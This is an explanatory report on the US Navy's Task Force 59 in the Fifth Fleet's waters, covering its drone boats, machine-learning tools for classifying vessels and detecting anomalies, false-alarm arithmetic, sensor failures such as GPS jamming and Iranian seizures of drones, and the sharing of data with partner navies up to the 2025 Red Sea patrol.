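# Task Force 59: drones, machine learning and the search for smugglers in the US Fifth Fleet's waters

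## What Task Force 59 is and why the Fifth Fleet set it up

Task Force 59 is a US Navy unit that operates drones around the Arabian Peninsula and uses artificial intelligence to sort through the data their sensors collect. The Navy created it in September 2021 under US Naval Forces Central Command (NAVCENT), its command for the Middle East, which shares a commander and a headquarters in Bahrain with the Fifth Fleet. The unit is best known for its unmanned surface vessels (USVs), which are crewless boats steered remotely, by onboard software or by both. Most of its work has been surveillance, including the search for boats smuggling drugs and weapons.

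The 2026 war with Iran damaged the Bahrain base, and Adm. Daryl Caudle, the Navy's top officer, told sailors that the Navy would not return soon (Ceder and Simkins, 2026, *Navy not returning to damaged Bahrain base ‘anytime soon,’ top officer says*).

### A lot of water and not many ships

The Fifth Fleet watches nearly 2.5 million square miles of sea, including the Persian Gulf, the Gulf of Oman, the Red Sea and parts of the Indian Ocean. The region includes 21 countries and three choke points for shipping: the Suez Canal, the Strait of Hormuz and the Bab al-Mandeb, at the southern end of the Red Sea, according to the Navy's announcement of the task force, *U.S. 5th Fleet Launches New Task Force to Integrate Unmanned Systems* (Franklin, 2021). Vice Adm. Brad Cooper, who commanded the fleet when the unit began, said the distance from Suez around the Arabian Peninsula to the top of the Gulf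 was 5,000 miles. He said that was perhaps too much for crewed ships to cover, in Marine Technology News' *Navy Establishing Unmanned Surface Vessel Fleet for Persistent ISR in Middle East* (2022).

Adm. Mike Gilday, then head of the Navy, said in August 2022 that the US and its partners had up to four or five ships in the Red Sea on any given day, Defense Daily reported. He likened this shortage to securing California with five patrol cars. California covers about 164,000 square miles, so each car would have to patrol more than 30,000.

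The shortage matters more because smugglers are hard to recognize. Many of them use dhows, the region's traditional wooden cargo and fishing vessels. UN experts found that most of the weapons smuggled to the Houthis, the Yemeni armed movement that Iran supplies, traveled through the Arabian Sea by dhow and smaller boat, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Experts Urge Intensifying Efforts to Combat Smuggling of Iranian Arms*. But dhows also do much of the region's ordinary trade and fishing. NATO Shipping Centre's *Identification guide for Dhows, Skiffs and Whalers in the High Risk Area*, a product of the campaign against Somali piracy, describes inshore boats as short as 5 meters and ocean-going ones of about 38 meters, and mentions estimates of more than 200 designs. Local vessels are often unregistered, and even countries with detailed registries lose track of dhows entering and leaving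 port.

Large ships are easier to follow because they broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio, using the Automatic Identification System (AIS). The rules in *AIS transponders*, from the IMO (the UN's shipping agency), require AIS on ships of 300 gross tonnage and up on international voyages, cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage and up on domestic voyages, and passenger ships of any size. Flag states may grant exemptions. A 10-meter fishing dhow is far below the tonnage thresholds.

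Observers call a vessel "dark" if it is not broadcasting, even if the rules don't require it to, so darkness alone is weak evidence of wrongdoing. *Enhancing Maritime Domain Awareness on Inland Waterways* (2025) notes that some crews switch off their transponders to hide smuggling or illegal fishing, but that a vast share of the world's vessels, mainly those under 15 to 20 meters, don't need a transponder. An alarm for every dark vessel would therefore go off for much of the fishing fleet. A signal doesn't prove innocence either, because a crew can broadcast a false position. Sharma (2026), in *DarkVesselNet*, lists this practice among the reasons to check AIS against satellite radar and photographs.

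The Houthis have exploited the same ambiguity for attacks by turning fishing skiffs into explosive drone boats. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) calculates that a boat moving at 40 knots covers five nautical miles in under eight minutes, which leaves a defender little time to tell a drone boat from nearby boats.

### From a radar contact to a boarding

For example, if a drone boat's radar picks up a hull in the Gulf of Oman that matches no AIS signal, the Navy has *detected* a vessel, meaning it knows that something is there and which way it is heading. If a camera then shows a dhow of about 20 meters with nets on deck, the Navy has a partial *identification* but still lacks the vessel's name, owner and home port.

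The sailors on watch compare the dhow's track with the local **pattern of life**, the normal traffic and behavior in an area. Say fishing boats there normally drift over the same shallow grounds and head home by morning, but this one runs straight south and stops for an hour beside a second boat. The watch now has grounds for suspicion but no evidence of a crime, since the two crews may be trading fuel or fish. It asks a frigate 30 miles away to send its helicopter. Using one sensor's detection to direct a crewed ship, aircraft or second sensor to take a closer look is called **cueing**. If the helicopter's crew sees bales on the deck, the frigate may attempt an **interdiction**, which means stopping, boarding and searching the dhow and seizing any illegal cargo.

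Throughout, the drone's operators, the headquarters and the frigate can follow the dhow on a **common operating picture**, a shared display of vessels and events that draws on many sensors. **Maritime domain awareness** means knowing which vessels are in an area, what they are doing and which of them matter. A common operating picture that showed thousands of unlabeled dots would provide very little of this awareness.

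In October 2022 Cooper told reporters that about 8,000 ships were under way in the Gulf. He said that no human could pick out the movement that broke the pattern, but that AI could, and that it was "pretty accurate". *Navy boosting USV presence, network capability in Middle East* (Eckstein, 2022) reports the remark without an error rate. The rate matters because software that wrongly flagged one ship in a hundred would raise 80 false alarms, and the fleet might have to send one of its few ships to check each one.

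Drones help most with the early steps. Leonardo Mazzucco, an analyst of Gulf naval affairs writing for the Stimson Center in 2024, says that the most common signs of an illicit cargo are a crew's refusal to communicate and packages floating near the dhow. A drone's camera might spot the packages if it were close enough, but the crew's refusal becomes clear only when somebody hails the boat.

A vessel can also come under suspicion before any sensor has found it. In October 2025 the Kenyan Navy stopped the MV Mashallah, an unregistered "fishing" dhow, 340 nautical miles east of Lamu and found over a tonne of methamphetamine aboard. According to the Institute for Security Studies' *Unregistered small vessels*, the Kenyans were acting on intelligence from a narcotics center in Bahrain and a coordination center in Seychelles. After a tip like that, the sensors only have to find one particular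 boat. Crediting a seizure to drones therefore requires knowing whether they raised the suspicion, helped locate a boat already under suspicion, or did neither.

### The founding

Task Force 59 began as a two-page white paper. On 9 September 2021 Cooper put Capt. Michael Brasseur in charge of the new unit. Brasseur specialised in maritime robotics and had helped start NATO's Maritime Unmanned Systems Initiative. According to Franklin, the aims Cooper gave the unit were to "enhance our maritime domain awareness" and "increase deterrence".

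The staff joined awareness and deterrence in the phrase "deterrence by detection". The idea is presumably that people who expect to be seen are less likely to break the law. The Navy can check its awareness against what ships later find, but deterrence is much harder to check because a smuggler who stays in port or picks another route never shows up in the Navy's figures.

Task Force 59 had 21 sailors, according to DefenseScoop's early 2022 profile, *Task Force 59*. Ten were reservists, including the chief executive of a cybersecurity company and one of Snapchat's earliest employees. Bryan Clark, a naval analyst at the Hudson Institute, liked the idea of bringing in such people but did not think the model would scale, since reservists go back to their day jobs. By the time Capt. Colin Corridan took over from Brasseur in 2023, the staff had grown to 30, with representatives from seven countries,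 according to NAVCENT's *Task Force 59 Welcomes New Commander during Ceremony in Jordan*.

Task Force 59 was too small to design its own boats. Ens. Schuyler Moore, its director of strategic plans, told Marine Technology News that it instead wanted products that companies had already matured for the commercial market. The Navy leased the boats and controlled their missions. Some were slow and could stay at sea for months, while others were fast enough to go and inspect a contact. Gilday argued that this approach was faster than a conventional ship or aircraft program, which takes seven to 15 years to get from first design to delivery. Seck explains in *Inside the Navy task group testing drone boats in the Red Sea* that the unit's officers are guarded about details in public because they are testing products the Navy has not yet bought and want to avoid seeming to endorse a company.

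### Who watches and who boards

Task Force 59 supplies information, while crewed ships from other units do the boarding. In DefenseScoop's *Navy’s Task Force 59 reaches full operational capability*, Cooper said the new data let commanders be "more predictive and precise in deploying our crewed assets".

Some of those ships operate under purely American command. Many others work for the Combined Maritime Forces (CMF), a naval partnership of 47 nations. The US vice admiral who leads NAVCENT and the Fifth Fleet also commands CMF, but participation is voluntary and members can decline any duty, according to NAVCENT's *Combined Maritime Forces*. A member may send a warship or just a liaison officer.

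Task Force 59 is a Fifth Fleet unit, separate from the five similarly named task forces of the Combined Maritime Forces (CMF). Of those five, Combined Task Force (CTF) 150 matters most for smuggling. It covers the Gulf of Oman and much of the Indian Ocean, and CMF says its mission includes stopping criminal and terrorist groups from using the sea to move weapons and narcotics. CTF 152 covers the Persian Gulf, CTF 153 covers the Red Sea and the Gulf of Aden, CTF 151 deals with piracy, and CTF 154 trains sailors. Command rotates among CMF's members, and Pakistan has commanded CTF 150 since January 2026.

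One ship can serve both chains of command. In January 2024 the US Coast Guard cutter *Clarence Sutphin Jr.* seized missile parts and other weapons bound for the Houthis. Mazzucco attributes that operation to US Central Command, NAVCENT's parent command. In April its crew boarded a dhow during an operation that CTF 150 led.

### From trials to operations

In January 2023 Cooper announced that Task Force 59 had reached full operational capability, the military's term for a unit that can do everything it was set up to do. He cited 11 bilateral exercises, three large international ones and more than 30,000 hours of USV operation. About 11,700 hours had passed since the founding, so that total averages only two or three boats at sea at any one time, in an area of 2.5 million square miles. By October 2023 the total had reached 55,000 hours across about 15 types of drone, according to Nextgov's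 *Navy’s 2-year-old robot task force eyes more AI* (2023).

On 3 January 2024 Task Force 59 commissioned a subordinate group, Task Group 59.1, under Lt. Luis Echeverria. Its purpose is to deploy unmanned systems operationally alongside human crews, according to NAVCENT's *Task Force 59 Launches New Unmanned Task Group 59.1* (2024). Echeverria explained in Breaking Defense's *Navy’s new Task Group 59.1 to usher unmanned systems into ‘operational realm’* that Task Force 59 brings in and experiments with new systems, while his group takes the ones that prove useful into real operations with US Navy, Coast Guard and CMF ships.

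In practice, the group has also continued testing. It was first assigned to send a small commercial boat, the Lightfish, into the Red Sea with untested deception equipment. "We failed," Echeverria said later. After improvements, the boat stayed out for 17 days and covered 600 nautical miles, averaging about 1.5 knots. In spring 2025, the group launched a handful of boats from Aqaba, Jordan, to observe the usual activity in the Red Sea while navigating without GPS, which hostile forces there jam or falsify.

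### The fleet of 100

The unit's most publicized plan was for a shared fleet. Early in 2022 the Fifth Fleet announced that it and its partners would have 100 USVs in the region by the summer of 2023. A mesh network, in which each drone or station can relay data for the others, would link them. The US would supply 20 and regional partners 80, and by October 2022 Bahrain and Kuwait had committed to buying some. In NAVCENT's *Fifth Fleet Commander Explains the Role of Unmanned, A.I. in Middle East* (2022), Cooper said that a network of partners could increase shared awareness "by 30 or 40 times", but gave no calculation. If spread evenly, each of the 100 boats would have had 25,000 square miles to cover, so the plan depended on choosing good positions and on partners sharing what their boats detected.

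By the end of summer 2023 the Navy counted about 50 boats, of which about 20 were American, according to Stars and Stripes (2024). The US had roughly met its quota, but its partners had provided only about 30 of the promised 80. In May 2024 a military official told the newspaper that the Navy had dropped the target number and now aimed for "an operational capability". The official was anonymous, which is a reason for some caution, but the fleet's spokesman did not contradict the story. He declined to discuss the initiative's status and could not name any country that had joined, citing those countries' sensitivities.

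Clark, who had spoken with Gulf and Fifth Fleet officials, said the Gulf states were interested in drones of their own but hesitated to share sensitive information with neighbors who are sometimes rivals. Joe Buccino, who had promoted the plan as chief spokesman for US Central Command, said the target "was always a bit of an aspiration" and that its deadline had moved at least three times. Michael Bohnert of the Rand Corporation saw no reason to hurry, because every navy was still learning from the war in Ukraine.

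Clark also thought that the Navy's attention in the region had moved toward combat, and later events support his view. A photograph in Seapower Magazine's *CENTCOM Launches First-Ever Multinational Attack Drone Task Force* (2026) shows a LUCAS one-way attack drone, operated by Task Force 59, taking off from the USS *Santa Barbara* in the Persian Gulf in December 2025. Capt. James Davenport had commanded the unit since that August.

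## How drone sensors and machine learning produce a picture of ship traffic

Task Force 59's surveillance starts with a sensor on a small boat and ends with a sailor in Bahrain who decides whether a contact deserves a closer look. The earlier hypothetical of a 20-meter dhow in the Gulf of Oman, now set at night, illustrates the steps in between. What the Navy learns about the dhow depends first on which kind of drone is nearby.

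### Slow boats and fast boats

The Saildrone Explorer, one of the slow boats, is 7 meters long, moves by wind and runs its radar and cameras on solar power. Naval Technology's *Saildrone Explorer Unmanned Surface Vessel (USV), USA* lists its endurance as 365 days. The longest stay the Navy has reported is more than 200 consecutive days, far longer than a crew could manage. Two Explorers had been in the southern Red Sea that long by September 2022, according to NAVCENT's *U.S. Navy Statement on Iranian Incident in Red Sea* (2022).

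A camera on a boat this small has a short range. If it sits 5 meters above the water, the horizon is about 8 kilometers away, which gives it a view of roughly 78 square miles. A hundred such boats would cover about 0.3 percent of the Fifth Fleet's waters at any moment. A dhow's wheelhouse would be visible from somewhat farther away, and a tanker from much farther. For a trial it planned for the US Coast Guard in 2020, Saildrone put six drones in a line inside an area of only 20 square miles south of Oahu.

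Saildrone later sent six of its larger Voyagers to the region. Each is 10 meters long and carries radar, cameras, an AIS transceiver and underwater microphones. Shephard's *Saildrone details ISR-focused 10m USV, Voyager* reports that the extra size allows a steadier data link and more power for sensors. The Voyager has a diesel-electric motor as well as a sail, and Saildrone says it can stay at sea for up to three months between services.

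The Navy chose MARTAC's T-38 Devil Ray early on for what Cooper, speaking to Marine Technology News, called "a high-speed sprint capability". In January 2024, Echeverria told Breaking Defense it was one of the boats his task group was operating. The Devil Ray can also carry weapons, and in October 2023 the Navy launched small munitions from one during an exercise in the Gulf.

Saronic's Corsair, another fast boat, has been in the region since March 2026 and has a top speed of 35 knots, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). gCaptain's *Billion Dollar USV Builder Saronic Scores Operational Milestone in Oman Rescue* reports that the 24-foot diesel boat has radar, cameras, a satellite link, room for 1,000 pounds of payload and a range of more than 1,000 nautical miles. Even if it could hold 35 knots for its full range, it would run out of fuel in about 29 hours. At lower speeds it can loiter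 for days, but not for 200. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit presents it in *Production Ready, Inexpensive, Maritime Expeditionary sUSV* as a way to detect, track and intercept fast boats that are trying to get away.

The Explorer and the Corsair work best as a pair. At 8 knots, the imagined dhow would cross an Explorer's whole field of view in about an hour. A Corsair 35 nautical miles away could get there in that time, but only if someone noticed the dhow early and sent the Corsair at once.

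### From the boat to the shore

The Explorer's radar measures the dhow's distance and direction from the drone. Combined with the drone's GPS position, these give the dhow's position, and a series of positions gives its course and speed. Software then looks for an AIS broadcast from about the same place, from which it can attach a registration number and country to the contact. A contact with no matching broadcast is called dark.

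A camera can show a vessel's type. Saildrone's *Eyes and Ears at Sea* described a system in 2020 in which the boat carries a ring of cameras and a graphics processor. A neural network on board scans the images for the kinds of object it has learned to recognize and alerts users ashore in real time when it finds a vessel. Graphics processors usually draw hundreds of watts, which is a lot for a small solar-powered boat, so the engineers put much of their effort into making the models run on less power. Radar and infrared cameras for night work were optional. Without infrared, a drone might detect a dhow only as a radar contact until sunrise.

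Processing images on the boat saves bandwidth, since an alert with one photograph is much smaller than a continuous video. But people ashore see only what the model flagged, so if it misses a dhow, they will probably never find out.

Other drones in Task Force 59's network send their video ashore over the mesh network for analysis. DefenseScoop reports that images and data also go through the cloud, meaning remote servers that several users can reach. At first the mesh worked only by line of sight, and the low antennas of small boats limited its range. In December 2022 the task force launched a Flexrotor, a small drone aircraft, from the US Coast Guard cutter *Emlen Tunnell* and used it as a relay. In The War Zone's *Navy's Task Force 59 To Keep Tabs On Iran*, Cmdr. Timothy Hawkins, then the Fifth Fleet's spokesman, called this "a significant breakthrough" because it extended the network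 over the horizon.

Cooper called the eventual goal a "digital ocean", in which every partner and every sensor, from the seabed to satellites, would add data to one continuously updated picture. Such a system needs good radios and data in a form that one program can read. The Navy worked on the second requirement at a trial in late 2022.

### Digital Horizon

Digital Horizon, a three-week event in Bahrain, ended on 15 December 2022. Seventeen companies took part with 15 systems, ten of them new to the Middle East, according to the U.S. Navy's *Task Force 59 Completes Digital Horizon Event* (2022). Brasseur said his staff ran about 30 tactical scenarios imitating activity they regularly saw in the region. Ocean News' *Digital Horizon* reports that the data went to the task force's Robotics Operations Center and that one of the boats on the network was off Western Australia.

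Accenture Federal Services, a contractor chosen through a Defense Innovation Unit competition, combined the feeds. Each maker's drone sent data in its own format, so Accenture's program Picard translated the data into a common one. A second program, GeoSpera, displayed the result on one screen, which the Navy called a "single pane of glass". Accenture's *Navy's Digital Horizon* (2023) lists 40 video streams, nine sources of AIS data and four sources of vessel detections or tracks. Picard stored everything centrally so that each program could query the store instead of the drones. This mattered most for video, because pulling even one feed twice could slow the network.

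BigBear.ai supplied the machine learning software, which scanned the video for anything unusual and passed on only what a person needed to see. The company called the product Ursa Minor at the time, but calls it Arcas in its later publications about the event.

Sailors could also steer a boat from the same screen by picking a point on the map, and the boat navigated there with no help from its maker. The Maritime Executive's *Digital Horizon* contrasts this with the older practice, in which one drone needed several operators and joysticks. But the demonstration covered five of the 15 systems. Stephen Carlon of Accenture said in Breaking Defense's *Accenture demos data vis, C2 for multiple USVs* (2022) that connecting each drone takes time and that not every drone had a task that justified it. Unmanned boats have no real standard for exchanging data, he said, so engineers must connect each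 model separately. That would have been a serious burden for the planned fleet of 100, since each partner was free to choose its own boats.

Two months later Task Force 59 held a week-long exercise with the United Arab Emirates Navy off the Emirati coast. Five USVs took part, including two Explorers, an L3Harris Arabian Fox and an Ocean Aero Triton from the American side. They filmed passing vessels and sent the images to operations centers ashore, where software helped detect, identify and classify what was in them. Lt. Jay Faylo, the lead planner, said in NAVCENT's *U.S., UAE Naval Forces Complete First-Ever Bilateral Unmanned Exercise* (2023) that his team had trained its software further on the new data, which he expected to improve detection. NAVCENT did not say how many images the USVs took or how much the software improved.

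### Training data and error rates

One of the software's two jobs is *classification*, or deciding what an object is, such as a dhow or a tanker. A neural network learns to do this from many images that people have labeled. Saildrone had collected about four million images at sea by 2020, and Cory Schillaci, one of its engineers, described machine learning as "teaching computers to memorize patterns". Classification is hard at sea because the whole image moves constantly.

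*Anomaly detection* means deciding whether a vessel is departing from the pattern of life, which the software learns from records of past traffic. The software might flag a ship outside the usual lanes or a boat fishing where nobody fishes. The training data are probably weaker for this task. Years of AIS records describe the movements of large ships well, but they omit fishing dhows that have never carried a transponder. To learn what dhows normally do, the software would need tracks from radar and cameras, which Task Force 59 had been collecting for little more than a year.

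Smuggling is also hard to label in the training data. A person can identify a dhow from a photograph, but a crew has to search the boat and report back before anyone can confirm that it is smuggling. Without those reports, the software can learn to detect rare activity but not to tell whether it is illegal.

BigBear.ai says it deployed three analytics tools and four computer-vision models at Digital Horizon, and that the vision models worked by day and night on video from 12 unmanned boats and one aircraft. In *The U.S. Navy Wants to Build the World's First Fully Autonomous Fleet*, the company says the models "accurately classified, labeled, and identified weapons systems aboard vessels". It gives no count of hits, misses or false alarms, so readers can't judge how accurate they were. Recognizing a mounted gun is also more useful against an attack boat than against a smuggler who hides rifles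 under fish.

According to the company's brochure *Arcas* (2023), the software can take in radio and radar emissions, weather, news and social media as well as AIS. It normally runs at the operations center, where it also monitors "model drift", the loss of accuracy when conditions differ from those in the training data. For example, a model trained on clear winter days might do worse in summer haze. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on new images, as in the UAE exercise.

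Of the companies from the exercise considered here, only Open Ocean Robotics, which makes small solar-powered boats, published a success rate. Its *Maritime Domain Awareness* says the DataXplorer boat identified the target vessel 80 percent of the time. The boat carried a forward-facing thermal camera, made ten trips totaling 364 nautical miles and stayed within about 22 nautical miles of shore. Most of the trips tested whether it could find dark vessels, and the company's operators passed the target's bearing, estimated distance and position to Task Force 59.

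If each outing had one target, the 80 percent figure means eight targets found out of ten, and a sample that small is compatible with a true rate from about 44 to 97 percent. The operators also presumably knew there was a target to find. The figure doesn't include false alarms, which matter more than misses when almost every vessel is innocent.

The Navy was still looking for better anomaly detection in 2026. In June it asked small businesses for a tool that would compare traffic around a warship with the local pattern of life, and it wrote that "no commercial answer to the problem exists", according to HigherGov's *Anomalous Behavior Detection and Alerting for Congested Maritime Environments*. This was a narrower problem than Task Force 59's, since the tool had to run on a ship without a large store of past traffic. Each alert had to include the reasons for it and a confidence level. The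 Navy said it wanted to automate the work because people who watch traffic for long periods get tired and miss things. A separate Navy program, MSA-DARK, had by then received $13.5 million to move a similar tool into operational use, Navy STP (2026) reports. The Navy has not publicly tied MSA-DARK to Task Force 59.

### Why an alert leads to a second look

Since nobody has published false-alarm rates for Task Force 59's software, the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are 10,000 vessels in an area and 10 of them are smuggling. A tool flags 95 percent of the smugglers and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. On average it catches 9.5 smugglers, which sounds excellent. But it also flags 5 percent of 9,990 innocent vessels, or about 500. The share of alerts that are right is

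9.5 / (9.5 + 499.5) ≈ 1.9%,

or about one in 54. If the fleet's ships could board ten boats a day, they would need seven weeks to work through one batch of alerts, and nearly all of the crews they searched would be innocent.

Reducing false alarms would raise the share of correct alerts far more than catching more smugglers would. Even if the tool caught all ten smugglers, only about one alert in 51 would be right. If it wrongly flagged only one innocent vessel in a thousand, about half of its alerts would be right.

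A second look can cut false alarms without a better tool. Suppose a drone with a camera inspects all 509 flagged vessels, with the same error rates as the first check. About 9 smugglers and 25 innocent vessels would still be flagged. Roughly one in four of them would be a smuggler, which might well be enough for a commander to send a ship.

This calculation assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes, and they may not. If the first tool flags the dhow because it is small, dark and far from its usual grounds, and the second check relies on the same facts, the second check adds almost no information. Ideally, the second check should use a different kind of evidence, such as bales on deck or a crew that won't answer the radio. In DefenseScoop's *U.S. Navy, Quad partners move to 'fingerprint' dark fleets in the Pacific*, Will Cocos of Vantor, a satellite company that sells ship-tracking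 software to the Navy in the Pacific, similarly said that "no single sensor gives you the full picture."

Intelligence can improve the odds even more. If a tip narrows the search to 20 dhows, one of which is carrying drugs, the same mediocre tool will be right about half the time when it flags a boat.

Short of a boarding, the watchstander who receives an alert about the imagined dhow can ignore it, wait for another hour of track, send a fast drone or ask a crewed ship for its helicopter. The fleet has practiced the handoff to crewed ships. Saildrone's *Integrating USVs & AI into an Operational Maritime Environment* describes an exercise in August 2022 in which an Explorer worked with an American cutter and a Bahraini warship, and another in January 2023 that paired two Explorers with a US destroyer. Saildrone says the tools "proved they could identify suspicious behaviors", but it doesn't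 say how many alerts were wrong.

### Where the chain breaks

**GPS interference** can make a drone misplace the ships it detects as well as send it off course. The drone works out every contact's position from its own, so a five-mile error in its own position puts a dhow five miles off too. A cargo ship that is broadcasting its true position may then look like two vessels, one dark and one invisible to radar. Jamming can also make ships broadcast wrong positions unintentionally. Saildrone says it responded with hardware and software that find the boat's position in several ways, and that its boats were the only unmanned craft to keep up surveillance under satellite-navigation interference in a 2025 exercise. *Delivering Persistent Maritime Awareness for Navies in the Middle East*, the company's own account, doesn't name the competitors or say how strong the interference was.

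Lost connections and low bandwidth remain problems even when an aircraft relays the signal. After Digital Horizon, Accenture called sending good video from remote boats "a significant constraint" and suggested putting a small version of its software on the boats. Saronic has tested Corsairs with their communications disabled and says they kept navigating safely, but a commander ashore would learn nothing about a dhow the boat is watching until the link returns.

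The makers' claims about **weather** are also mostly about the boats. Open Ocean Robotics reports that DataXplorer kept patrolling in 2-meter swells and winds above 50 knots, and that it rights itself if it capsizes. Saronic reports no loss of performance in waves of more than 5 feet, in a company account that Marine Link carried. Neither company gives a separate detection rate for rough water, where a small wooden hull can disappear behind a wave and a pitching camera has trouble holding it in view.

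Boats also break down. The Navy patrolled with small speedboats called GARCs during the 2026 war and reported that they had run for 450 hours and covered 2,200 miles. A source told Reuters that one had become inoperable in a failed test in the Middle East, according to Marine Link's *US drone boats are unmanned and deployed in conflict with Iran* (2026). Hawkins, by then a spokesman for US Central Command, declined to discuss test failures.

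Capture is the best publicly documented failure. Late on 29 August 2022, the Fifth Fleet saw an Iranian Revolutionary Guard support ship, the *Shahid Baziar*, towing an Explorer in the Gulf. The patrol ship USS *Thunderbolt* and a helicopter responded, and the Iranians dropped the line and left about four hours later, according to NAVCENT's *U.S. Navy Foils Iranian Attempt to Capture Unmanned Vessel in Arabian Gulf* (2022).

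Three days later, the Iranian frigate *Jamaran* lifted two more Explorers out of the Red Sea. Two American destroyers, each with a helicopter, stayed with it until it released the drones the next morning, 18 hours later. The drones came back without their cameras. Al-Monitor's *Cameras missing from US Navy drones briefly seized by Iran, Pentagon says* (2022) reported that it was unclear whether the Iranians had taken the cameras or knocked them off.

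The two navies disagreed about where the drones had been. Iranian media said the *Jamaran* had repeatedly found them in shipping lanes and warned their operator, Janes reported. The US Navy said they were at least four nautical miles from the nearest lane. Iran's navy also called them "abandoned", and its chief of staff, Mohammad Bagheri, warned that Iranian ships would do the same again, according to Crisis Group.

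The Navy responded partly by saying it had little to lose, since the Explorers used commercial technology and stored no sensitive data. It also kept sailing them, and by January 2023 Hawkins could cite four major exercises in the same waters without another incident. Still, the drones were meant to spare crewed ships, and recovering two drones had occupied two destroyers for most of a day.

The sensors can't detect hidden cargo, even when everything else works. A camera can show a dhow's deck and radar can track its path, but neither can reveal a package under the ice in a fish hold or behind a false bulkhead. Better software can't fix this, so someone has to board the dhow and search it.

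## Operations centers, partner navies and the 2026 war

In the years before the 2026 war, images and alerts from Task Force 59's drones went to its Robotics Operations Center in Manama, Bahrain. According to the U.S. Navy, watchstanders, the sailors on duty there, could see the combined display from Digital Horizon. Other commands also sent people to watch. A photograph in the *U.S. Central Command Photo Gallery* shows Fifth Fleet personnel at the center on 7 October 2022, watching pictures from an unmanned surface vessel during the exercise Phantom Scope.

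The exercise was a simple test of the link between the drones and shore. Three Saildrone Explorers worked off Bahrain with an American destroyer, a US Coast Guard cutter and two British minehunters. Seapower reported that the drones found practice objects in the water and sent pictures of them to command centers in Bahrain. Cooper said more eyes on the water would let the fleet "position our crewed ships to react more rapidly".

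### From the screen to the ship

Suppose a watchstander decides, after an alert from an Explorer, that a ship should inspect the imagined dhow. Task Force 59 has no frigate to send, so its staff would have to pass the dhow's position, course and photograph to whoever controls the nearest suitable ship. That might be the Fifth Fleet or, for a ship on CMF duty, CTF 150. That command would weigh the request against the ship's other work and issue an order, and the ship's captain would decide how to approach.

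This route is an inference from the command structure. The Navy has not published the procedure or said how long an alert takes to reach a captain. A dhow travelling at 8 knots moves four nautical miles every half hour, so a helicopter sent after a delay may not find it unless the drone keeps it in view.

Putting the different commands in one room presumably helps. A photograph from DVIDS (2022), the US military's media service, shows staff from CTF 152, the CMF task force for the Persian Gulf, watching a USV's video with Fifth Fleet personnel in the center on 26 October 2022. CTF 152 was leading an exercise with ships from Bahrain, Saudi Arabia, Britain and the United States.

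### The hub at Aqaba

Slow boats sent from Bahrain to the Red Sea would have to sail most of the 5,000 miles around the Arabian Peninsula, which would take close to two months at 3 knots. Jordan's naval base at Aqaba, by contrast, is on a northern arm of the Red Sea. In November 2021, after briefing the head of Jordan's navy, the Fifth Fleet announced that the base would become a joint hub for Saildrones, according to NAVCENT's *U.S. Navy, Jordan Partner on New Unmanned Systems Integration* (2021).

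NAVCENT (2021) reported that the first Explorer left Aqaba on 12 December 2021. The launch opened an exercise called Digital Horizon, a name the Navy reused for its trial in Bahrain a year later. Task Force 59 later brought other drones to Aqaba. Faylo launched a small Airfox aircraft there in February 2022, and a photograph published by The War Zone shows a Devil Ray and an Explorer operating together in the Gulf of Aqaba that September.

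Public sources document only two Task Force 59 hubs, in Bahrain and Aqaba. AGSI's *Emerging Technologies and U.S. Military Power in the Gulf*, a 2026 analysis from a research institute on the Gulf states, names the same two. It also describes Talon Synapse, a joint US-Emirati task force that is separate from Task Force 59. Talon Synapse opened in Abu Dhabi in late August 2026 with about 20 specialists and works on military AI, including regional security monitoring.

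### What partners gave and what they saw

Bahrain was the first partner. On 23 September 2021, two weeks after the unit's founding, the commanders of Bahrain's navy and coast guard visited the American base and committed to helping NAVCENT bring drones into regional operations. The U.S. Navy (2021) announced an exercise for the following month, but its announcement included no terms for sharing data.

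The exercise, New Horizon, lasted two days. Small MANTAS T-12 USVs sailed with American patrol craft and Bahraini forces, according to DVIDS's *NAVCENT Task Force Completes First Unmanned Integration Exercise At Sea*. A photograph in All Hands, the US Navy's magazine, shows an Egyptian frigate working with an Explorer in the Red Sea in April 2022. So partners contributed harbors, warships and staff. In return, they got at least some of the drones' pictures and practice with drones that most of them did not own.

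It is harder to establish whether they all saw the same live picture, though Cooper certainly wanted something like it. According to Franklin, he talked of expanding "our common operating picture" with the region's navies when he launched the unit. A year later he described the goal as a network "operated with our partners".

The public evidence indicates that partners' officers in Bahrain saw selected live feeds and that their governments received selected information. The evidence for live sharing in Bahrain is good, since CMF officers there watched drone video during exercises and, in 2025, during a real patrol. No public evidence shows that a partner's headquarters at home had the full picture around the clock, or that partners fed their own coastal radars into it. Clark's report that Gulf states were reluctant to share sensitive information with their neighbors suggests that they mostly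 didn't supply radar data. Confidential arrangements may exist, since the fleet would not even name the countries in its planned network of 100 boats.

When a dhow leaves one navy's waters for another's, the second navy can take over the track if the two share a live picture. If the second navy gets only a summary a day later, a dhow making 8 knots may be 190 nautical miles from its last reported position.

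### Tracking Iranian vessels in 2023

In September 2023 the Fifth Fleet used drones in a larger operation around the Strait of Hormuz, where Iran had recently seized merchant ships. Over several days, American forces used 12 air, surface and underwater drones to follow ships and small boats of the Iranian Navy and the Revolutionary Guard's separate naval force, according to NAVCENT's *U.S. 5th Fleet Enhances Middle East Maritime Security with Unmanned Capabilities* (2023).

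Seven of the fleet's task forces took part, including those for surface warfare, patrol aircraft and mine clearance. Capt. Joe Baggett, NAVCENT's director of maritime operations, said the fleet had used aerial and underwater drones in the region for years. The new part was adding USVs and running all of them together with crewed forces.

The operation was a better test than an exercise with practice targets, because the Iranian crews were not cooperating. It was easier in one way than a search for smugglers, because the Navy already knew which vessels to track. NAVCENT did not say how many vessels the force tracked, how often it lost one, or how many the drones found before a crewed ship or aircraft did. All seven task forces were American, so the operation is not evidence of sharing with partners.

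### Four boats in half the Red Sea

The strongest example of sharing came in 2025, when Task Force 59 let a multinational command use its boats. Between February and April, CTF 153, the CMF task force for the Red Sea, ran four of the unit's USVs on a continuous patrol of more than 50 days. Capt. Jorge McKee, an Australian, was in command. His staff and their Italian predecessors had spent nearly a year preparing with Task Force 59.

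Combined Maritime Forces (CMF) said the boats sent live radar data and day and night video to its headquarters in Bahrain. CTF 153's operators controlled them remotely, with help from civilian and US Navy specialists. This was CMF's first surveillance patrol with USVs, and it let coalition staff direct the surveillance instead of only watching someone else's video.

McKee said the patrol also produced observations of ship traffic that were "easily shared with regional partners". That sounds more like passing on findings than giving every partner the live feed.

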